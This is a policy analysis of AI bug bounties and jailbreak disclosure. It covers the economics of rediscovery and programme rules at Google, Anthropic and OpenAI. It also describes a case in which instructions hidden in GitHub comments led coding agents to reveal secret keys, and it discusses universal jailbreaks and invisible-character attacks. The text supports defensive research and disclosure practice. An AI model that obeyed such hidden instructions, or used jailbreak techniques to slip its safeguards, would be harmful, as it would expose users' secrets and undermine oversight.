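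Even under the interpretation most favourable to disclosure, finding half of the flaws would take at least two and a half years. Someone would eventually find every flaw in that case, so disclosure would mainly make the harm happen sooner. Rescorla calculated that disclosure would be justified only if discovery by an attacker did at least 12% to 52% more harm than discovery by a friendly researcher, depending on how heavily society discounts future harm.

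Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found signs that researchers were using up the undiscovered flaws in the OpenBSD operating system. He and Stuart Schechter then studied a larger dataset and found that this depletion had started later and was slower than he first estimated.

#### How often two people find the same flaw

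Lillian Ablon and Timothy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a rare collection of more than 200 *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's maker. Each year, someone else found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws that their holders had kept secret, according to CyberScoop. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the average flaw lasted 6.9 years and that the risk of someone else finding and disclosing it in the first 90 days was below 1%, but cautions that the collection was small and may have been unusual. The 5.7% figure also counts only flaws that became public, and a second attacker who found one would probably keep it secret.

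*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate. In its data, 12.7% of vulnerabilities had more than one finder. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome between 2009 and 2017 and 21.9% for Android in 2016 and 2017. These figures come from a revised edition, published after *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the first. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries happened within a month.

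Ablon and Bogart examined flaws that someone had managed to keep secret, while Herr and colleagues examined reported flaws, probably including many that were easy to find. The rate also depends on the period chosen, as Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017) show in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, the slides for a conference talk. If the rate is 5.7% every year, another person has a 44% chance of finding and disclosing a given flaw within ten years.

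Under Rescorla's formula, a figure of 5.7% means that secret attacks would have to cost more than 16 times as much as public ones to justify disclosure. At 44%, they would have to cost only about 1.25 times as much.

### Why product flaws favour the bounty

Rescorla's argument depends on a delay between the announcement of a fix and its installation. A flaw in ChatGPT's website code involves much less delay, because OpenAI can change its own servers and protect every user at once. If the researcher publishes only after the repair, as Parameter Labs did, *C*pub is close to zero. Reporting then helps whenever there is any chance an attacker would have found the flaw.

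The benefit may still be small. Suppose secret attacks through a flaw would cost users $1 million, and an attacker has a 5.7% chance of finding it within a year. Reporting the flaw then prevents an average of $57,000 in harm over that year. If the finder was about to sell the method to a criminal who would certainly use it, the same report prevents the whole $1 million. Diverting one such sale is worth as much as finding about 18 similar flaws unknown to anyone else, so a bounty's value depends heavily on whether it diverts sales or prompts new discoveries.

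This calculation assumes that the criminal can't replace the lost method. If another seller offers an equivalent one for slightly more money, the bounty raises the criminal's costs without stopping the attack.

### If jailbreaks are infinite

The main difficulty with jailbreaks is that attackers can replace a blocked one with another, and Google's staff think a model may have an infinite number of them. If an attacker searches at random among all possible methods and five of them work, blocking one makes the average search 25% longer. If 10,000 work, blocking one makes it 0.01% longer. A programme could therefore pay for hundreds of jailbreaks without making much difference to a determined attacker.

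But a huge number of working prompts may come from far fewer techniques, and blocking one trick may stop a thousand rewordings of it. Many attackers also copy whatever is popular online instead of searching at random, so blocking a popular jailbreak affects everyone who relies on it. Rescorla similarly allowed that people may keep rediscovering the obvious flaws while a large population of obscure ones hardly shrinks. If so, blocking the obvious jailbreaks would stop casual users but not experts.

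Universal jailbreaks of well-defended systems may be scarcer. Entrants in Anthropic's February 2025 contest found just one in about 3,700 hours. Removing it would help a great deal if very few existed, but very little if there were many that were all hard to find. The number of successes is consistent with either.

The overlap between independent finders can be used to estimate how many jailbreaks exist. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two teams work separately and each finds 20 jailbreaks, ten of which are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or 40. If they have only one in common, the estimate is 400. The method tends to underestimate the total because both teams are more likely to find the easy jailbreaks, and someone has to decide when two jailbreaks count as the same.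 Even so, the estimate would be more informative than a count of reports. We could learn more from 0DIN's claim to have held 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 if we knew how many of them other people had also found.

### Can one report stop a whole class?

The best reply to the scarcity argument is that a single report can let a developer block many attacks, including some that nobody has reported yet. The developer can generate thousands of variations on the reported prompt and train a classifier on them. If this stops 30% of all working methods, an attacker who searches at random will need about 43% longer on average to find one that still works, however many there were originally.

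Google tested its Gemini defences on variations of the calendar attacks, but SafeBreach still found another route. A report helps more when the resulting defence also blocks attacks beyond the reported examples. Developers can measure this by holding back some reported attacks and testing the new defence on them. They need to hold back whole techniques, because a defence may easily block a reworded version of an attack used to develop it.

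The idea of paying for broad improvements predates AI bounties. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the zero-day market that the company worked on with researchers from MIT and Harvard. In the model, bounties helped defenders find flaws faster, especially in less mature software, but rewarding people who built tools for finding flaws reduced attackers' stockpiles more efficiently. eWEEK reported that bounties mainly removed the easy flaws. Katie Moussouris, then HackerOne's chief policy officer, said that bounties alone were not the more efficient way to "drain the offensive pool".

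The results come from a model whose assumptions may not suit AI, and HackerOne had an interest in the subject. Still, they suggest a developer could price these attacks differently, paying a small sum for a single working prompt and a much larger one for a program or set of examples that exposes a whole class of jailbreaks.

### Do contests train attackers?

A bounty programme invites people to practise attacking the organisation that runs it. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a study of how organisations run these programmes, describes hackers as the organisations' potential "enemies". Jailbreak contests may be riskier than ordinary bounties, because beginners get tasks of suitable difficulty and learn at once whether an attack worked. They can also practise without risking their accounts.

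Most people who try ordinary bounty hunting learn too little to succeed. Wang and colleagues found that the vast majority of newcomers to Google's programme never found a flaw. People probably learn more from contests, since many entrants succeed at least once. Suppose a contest teaches 400 people to hijack agents, and half of them would have learned elsewhere. If 1% of the other 200 later misuse the skill, the contest has created two attackers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those two do and on how much the developers learn from the attacks they collect.

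An organiser with more applicants than places could test this by choosing entrants at random, then comparing how often developers later suspend admitted and rejected applicants for misuse. Serious misuse is probably so rare that the test would need thousands of applicants, and some would attack systems under other names. Meanwhile, organisers can limit vetting to the most dangerous tasks and still admit beginners to contests where the worst outcome is a wrongly cancelled order or a misleading summary.

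### A study that could settle the question

A developer with many AI products could start paying for jailbreaks in a random half of them and wait six months before doing so in the rest. Investigators would count how many attack methods first appeared in each group's misuse records before and after the change. They would have to search all the records with the same detection software, because reports help a developer recognise attacks, and better detection could make misuse appear to rise. The table gives invented results.

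| | New methods in the six months before | New methods in the six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Products that start paying | 600 | 420 |
| Products that wait | 600 | 540 |

New methods fell by 180 in the first group and by 60 in the second, so the bounty appears to have prevented about 120. If new methods appear independently, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 46, so 120 would be fairly strong evidence. With a tenth as many methods in every cell, the bounty would appear to have prevented 12, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 15.

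A fall in misuse could come from diversion or from better defences. Investigators could separate these by looking at the weeks between the opening of the bounty and the first resulting fix, when diversion could reduce the number of new methods but better defences could not. They should also count reports through every channel, including unpaid ones, to find out how many people had just moved to the bounty form from another channel. If total reports rose while misuse stayed the same, the bounty would mostly have produced new research, at least in the short term.

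Attackers might move to products without a bounty, which would make the bounty look more effective than it is. A rise in misuse of those products would be a warning sign of this shift. Investigators could also track asking prices for attack methods on private markets. Prices should rise if fewer people are selling, but better defences could also raise them by making working methods scarcer.

The study would work best for common attacks, such as ordinary prompt injections, because the investigators could count enough of them. Universal jailbreaks may appear in a single developer's records only a few times a year. To study those, several developers would have to pool their records, change the scope of their bounties at different times, and agree in advance on which attacks count as the same.

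## Who learns of an attack once it is reported?

When a researcher reports an attack to a bounty programme, one company learns of it. Other developers may have the same weakness, and customers may be able to protect themselves, but both groups find out only if the researcher or the company tells them. Some programmes ask researchers only to allow time for a fix before disclosing the attack, while others require secrecy even after the fix.

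### What researchers may publish

Google's terms are among the loosest. Under its policy of buying "bugs, not silence", researchers can publish and still collect the reward if they first give Google time to fix the flaw. In late 2024, about a year before it opened its separate AI programme, Google confirmed that this policy also applies to AI flaws. It said its staff regularly comment on drafts that researchers send them.

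Anthropic's public bounty covers flaws in its code and infrastructure but not jailbreaks. In its rules of May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell anyone that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. The rules set no deadline for this confirmation, though they refer researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. Anthropic may share the details with third parties when it needs their help with a fix.

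In 2023 OpenAI banned researchers from publishing reported flaws, but it has since allowed at least some publication. Parameter Labs publicly described the ChatGPT flaw it had found two days after the web versions blocked the attack. Longpre and colleagues, who compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, list OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd among the nine that allow public disclosure. The announcement of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty doesn't mention publication.

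The invited programmes are much stricter. Members of Anthropic's jailbreak programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers, the names of other members or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may store, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. OpenAI's biology bounties and Gray Swan's private arenas also require confidentiality agreements.

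| Programme | Who may learn of the method before a fix | Who may learn of it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI programme | Google; a researcher who publishes early loses the reward | Anyone |
| Anthropic's public bounty | Anthropic and third parties that help with the fix | Anyone, once Anthropic has confirmed in writing |
| OpenAI's public bounties | OpenAI | Anyone, in at least some cases |
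| Anthropic's invited jailbreak programme | Anthropic and anyone it chooses to tell | The same, unless Anthropic consents to more |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | OpenAI | Participants remain under a confidentiality agreement |

A flaw may stay unpublished even when the researcher has permission to publish it. The researcher may not bother to write it up after collecting the reward, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports themselves.

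### Why AI flaws don't fit the usual practice

Coordinated disclosure is simplest when one company can fix a flaw completely, because the researcher can publish as soon as it is fixed. Many AI flaws have no complete fix. If the researcher has to wait for one, the method may stay secret forever. Publishing after a fixed period, such as the 90 days Google requested for the Gemini calendar attacks, may give readers a method that still works with small changes.

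The same method may work on several companies' models. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks researchers who find such a flaw to report it to each company separately, and promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws elsewhere. But it also tells researchers not to reveal a flaw in its own systems to third parties before receiving Anthropic's confirmation. The safest reading is that a researcher may tell Google about a flaw in Gemini immediately, without mentioning that Claude has it too.

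Reporting a flaw to only some of the affected developers helps more with some types of flaw than with others. If a hidden instruction can hijack four companies' agents and a researcher tells only three of the companies, the users of those three are safer and the users of the fourth are no worse off. But if a jailbreak gets the same dangerous answer from four equally capable models, fixing three of them barely hinders an attacker, who can use the fourth. Jailbreak reports therefore need to reach every affected developer, but posting a jailbreak publicly to reach them all also gives it to attackers.

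Even researchers who try to reach several companies can find it hard. Piao and colleagues recall that researchers had earlier told providers of commercial language systems that invisible characters in a text could mislead the systems. The researchers received little response, and most providers had not introduced a fix at the time.

Customers may not learn that anything was wrong. A developer can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone, so people who relied on the old version have no reason to check what it did with their data. Makers of ordinary software often announce a flaw under a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Companies use automatic scanners to check whether they run an affected version. A scanner can't do this for a hosted model if the customer doesn't know which version is running.

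For a few flaws, such as an image generator producing sexual images of children, a researcher may break the law by possessing or submitting an example. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems explain what to do in such a case. Google, for instance, directs people to a separate channel for illegal content.

### One weakness in three companies' agents

A case from 2025 and 2026 shows how far news of a shared weakness can spread. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lets programmers run automatic jobs when someone comments on their code or proposes a change. Some use AI agents for these jobs, such as checking a proposed change for security flaws. The agents often have access to secret keys that let software use other services.

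Security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, found that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub might reveal keys after reading instructions an outsider had written in a comment or title. The researchers reported the weakness to all three companies, which confirmed it, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

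| Company | Reward | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, removed one of the agent's tools and updated its documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | Classed the flaw as a known limitation of the design |

Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and paid in November. GitHub at first said it already knew of the issue and couldn't reproduce it, but paid in March 2026. None of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic updated its documentation, but customers would have had to look for it. People who had set their jobs to use an older version of an agent might never have learned that they were exposed.

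Everyone else learned of the shared pattern when Guan described it on his blog. He thought it probably applied to many other agents that read text from strangers and hold secrets, including some that handle email or workplace chat. The people who run those agents got the warning at the same time as potential attackers. Guan also told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle after the fix, though an attacker would have to change the text. He had not attempted a full bypass.

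The $100 reward looks small for a flaw that Anthropic rated 9.4 out of 10, but it may reflect the type of remedy more than the danger to customers. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. It may have applied a similar rule in November 2025, although it also changed the agent.

Anthropic gave more public notice of a related flaw later in 2026. At the Black Hat security conference in August, researchers from Novee described weaknesses in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Anthropic issued several patches and eventually assigned a CVE. Google rated its flaw 10.0, the highest score, and changed which material its agent trusts by default. OpenAI made its own jobs safer and warned in its documentation that one of the files its agent reads may contain an attacker's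 text.

Novee traced these weaknesses to the software around the models, which controls their tools and permissions. That software has numbered versions, so a company can publish a CVE and tell customers which update they need, even if the model itself still can't resist every hidden instruction.

### A shared route for reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposes a way to get reports to everyone affected. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarise it in a post called *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They say many researchers either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one of the affected developers. The paper recommends a standard report, wider programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports on.

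Suppose a researcher finds that the hidden line about pineapples works on several companies' shopping agents. Under the proposal, she would fill in one form with the names of the agents, the time of each test, the steps to reproduce the attack and the policies it breaks. She would also say how often the attack works, which would help with triaging intermittent flaws. The centre would send her report to the agents' developers and to shops that had built services on them. It would also set a publication date and handle developers' requests for more time.

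The centre would need to know whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* suggests adding tags to each report, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which supports the idea, explains how organisations could subscribe to those tags. For example, Meta could receive every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model, while a government agency could subscribe to reports about effects on cybersecurity. This would work for products that name their model, but many companies don't say which model they use.

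Longpre and Appel also want developers to accept anonymous reports, which would protect researchers who fear a lawsuit. They want developers to pay for reports of safety problems as well as security flaws.

#### What has changed since 2025

The standard report has made the most progress. In April 2025 the team was planning a prototype website and discussing a trial of the centre with possible partners, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). By June 2026, Longpre and colleagues had built FLARE-AI, a free form that turns one set of answers into a machine-readable report. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and hides questions that don't apply.

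Researchers can download the report and send it themselves, or let FLARE-AI send it to recipients they choose from a list of dozens. The FLARE-AI team worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. Several of the organisations involved have agreed to connect their systems to the form. In early tests, researchers used the form to report real flaws they had already found, which helped the team correct confusing questions. The tests didn't measure whether the form leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them sooner.

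FLARE-AI delivers reports but does only part of the proposed centre's job, because someone still has to negotiate a publication date that suits several companies. CERT already does this for ordinary software. Longpre and colleagues think AI developers should make more use of CERT and similar bodies. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Anthropic has argued in its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers should disclose significant risks and remedies to one another.

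Bug bounty programmes have broadened only partly. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers more than security flaws, as the 2025 paper recommended, but neither it nor Anthropic's public bounty pays for jailbreaks. Anthropic does provide an email address for reporting them.

Wider sharing also creates more chances for a leak. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a method before the fix, and leaks were independent, sending it to 30 recipients would create a 26% chance of at least one leak. Each recipient of a FLARE-AI report has a copy, although FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports for thieves to attack. For a dangerous jailbreak, a researcher might therefore send the full method only to developers whose models it affects, and a brief description to everyone else.

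### What legal protection do researchers have?

A researcher may hesitate to report a flaw if the report is also evidence that she broke a law or a company's terms. According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it's unclear whether testing a chatbot for racial bias counts as security research.

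*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who study AI safety in good faith and follow established disclosure practices (a legal safe harbour), and not to close their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The second promise matters because researchers can't test ChatGPT or Claude without access. The paper also criticized companies such as Meta and Anthropic for reserving the right to decide for themselves who was acting in good faith.

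In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in favour of such protection, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which also supports it. In a policy proposal that June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, three supporters of the idea, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), wrote that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

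#### The Copyright Office's decision of 2024

Supporters also sought a new exemption from copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and security research already has one. The proposed exemption would have let researchers bypass these locks to test AI systems for bias, harmful output and similar problems.

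The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an advocacy group, argued that researchers were very likely being deterred, citing the many signatures on a letter about the issue. NTIA, a US government agency that the Copyright Office must consult, also supported protecting this research. But the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, rejected the exemption in October 2024.

HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that the Copyright Office denied the researchers an exemption from Section 1201 partly for lack of evidence that the law significantly discouraged their research. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* that the Office had also looked at each harm the supporters described and found that an exemption would not cure it. Wilson stressed that this was not a judgement on the research.

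An exemption from Section 1201 would protect a researcher who bypassed a technical lock, but it would not stop a company from closing her account. The signatures showed that many people were worried, but not that this law was the cause.

The decision did help researchers in one way. At the Hacking Policy Council's request, the Copyright Office confirmed that the usual techniques for this research don't violate Section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Researchers who use only those techniques therefore have less need of an exemption, though they may still be sued under other laws or lose their accounts.

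#### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for its clients to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them over authorised work.

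The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose Ines tests a travel firm's chatbot, which runs on another company's model. If only the travel firm has adopted the safe harbour, the firm can't sue her over good-faith research, and it must support her if the model's developer sues her. But it can't stop the developer from closing her account.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour, for traditional security research, by default in new programmes. Clients must opt in to the AI version, which doesn't change a programme's scope, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. A company can therefore promise not to sue someone for testing a jailbreak and still pay nothing for it. HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* among the recommendations its AI safe harbour follows.

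HackerOne also says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith or withdraw protection afterwards. This is close to the 2024 proposal. But Anthropic, a HackerOne client, still reserved the decision about good faith for itself in the rules for its public bounty in May 2026. Researchers should therefore read the programme's terms as well as the platform's.

| Measure | What it protects | Main gap |
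|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Good-faith security researchers from federal charges under the main hacking law | Private lawsuits and account bans |
| Safe-harbour proposal, 2024 | Good-faith AI researchers from lawsuits and account bans | Applies only if companies adopt it |
| Copyright Office decision, 2024 | Confirms that usual AI testing techniques don't violate Section 1201 | No exemption for bypassing locks |
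| HackerOne's AI safe harbour, 2026 | Good-faith research on an adopter's own AI systems | Systems that belong to anyone else |

A researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement is still bound by it even if she is protected from a lawsuit over her testing, and she may be sued if she publishes the result.

### When should a method stay secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. A single success might harm a great many people, and the potential victims can't protect themselves by changing a setting or installing an update. Only the developers of affected models can act on the details. Secrecy is still useful after a fix, because an attacker could adapt the old method to get around the fix.

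Those reasons justify keeping the method from the public, but not from other developers. Yet Anthropic's invited programme, which deals with biological threats, forbids members to report a jailbreak to another company without Anthropic's consent. Researchers in its public bounty are free to report similar flaws elsewhere. Anthropic can share a jailbreak with other developers, but the researcher can't make sure that it does. An exception for confidential reports to affected developers would let researchers warn them without revealing the method to the public.

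Hidden instructions that hijack agents are different because customers can often defend themselves. A company that had known of Guan's findings could have taken the secret keys away from its agent or stopped it from reading strangers' comments. It would have needed to know only which agents were at risk and what to switch off. Developers could publish that information as soon as they confirm a flaw and withhold the exact text of the attack until later.

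Publication also lets outsiders check developers' claims. If a company announces that it has fixed a flaw, independent researchers can test the fix only if they know roughly how the attack worked. Anthropic's confidentiality terms allow the company to publish results from its invited programme but bar participants from contradicting them with details of their own. An organisation such as the UK AI Security Institute could examine the methods in confidence and publish its conclusions, but readers would have to trust the institute.

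A company with good reasons to keep attack methods secret can still publish the results of its bounty programme. Anthropic reported the number of participants, their estimated hours and the number of winners for its February 2025 contest. It could do the same for its invitation-only programme, and OpenAI could say whether anyone has won its biology bounties. Both companies could also report how long their fixes took and how often later tests defeated them, since none of these figures would help anyone make a weapon.

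Anthropic has already relaxed one confidentiality rule after criticism. In Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in ordinary software, about 50 major organisations used its Mythos model and at first had to keep their discoveries to themselves. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says critics argued that this left smaller organisations exposed to attack. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic then let participants tell other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, provided they followed responsible disclosure practices. Many of those recipients can repair software or switch it off, but few could do anything about a biology jailbreak. A similar change for biology jailbreaks should therefore start by letting researchers tell other model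 developers.
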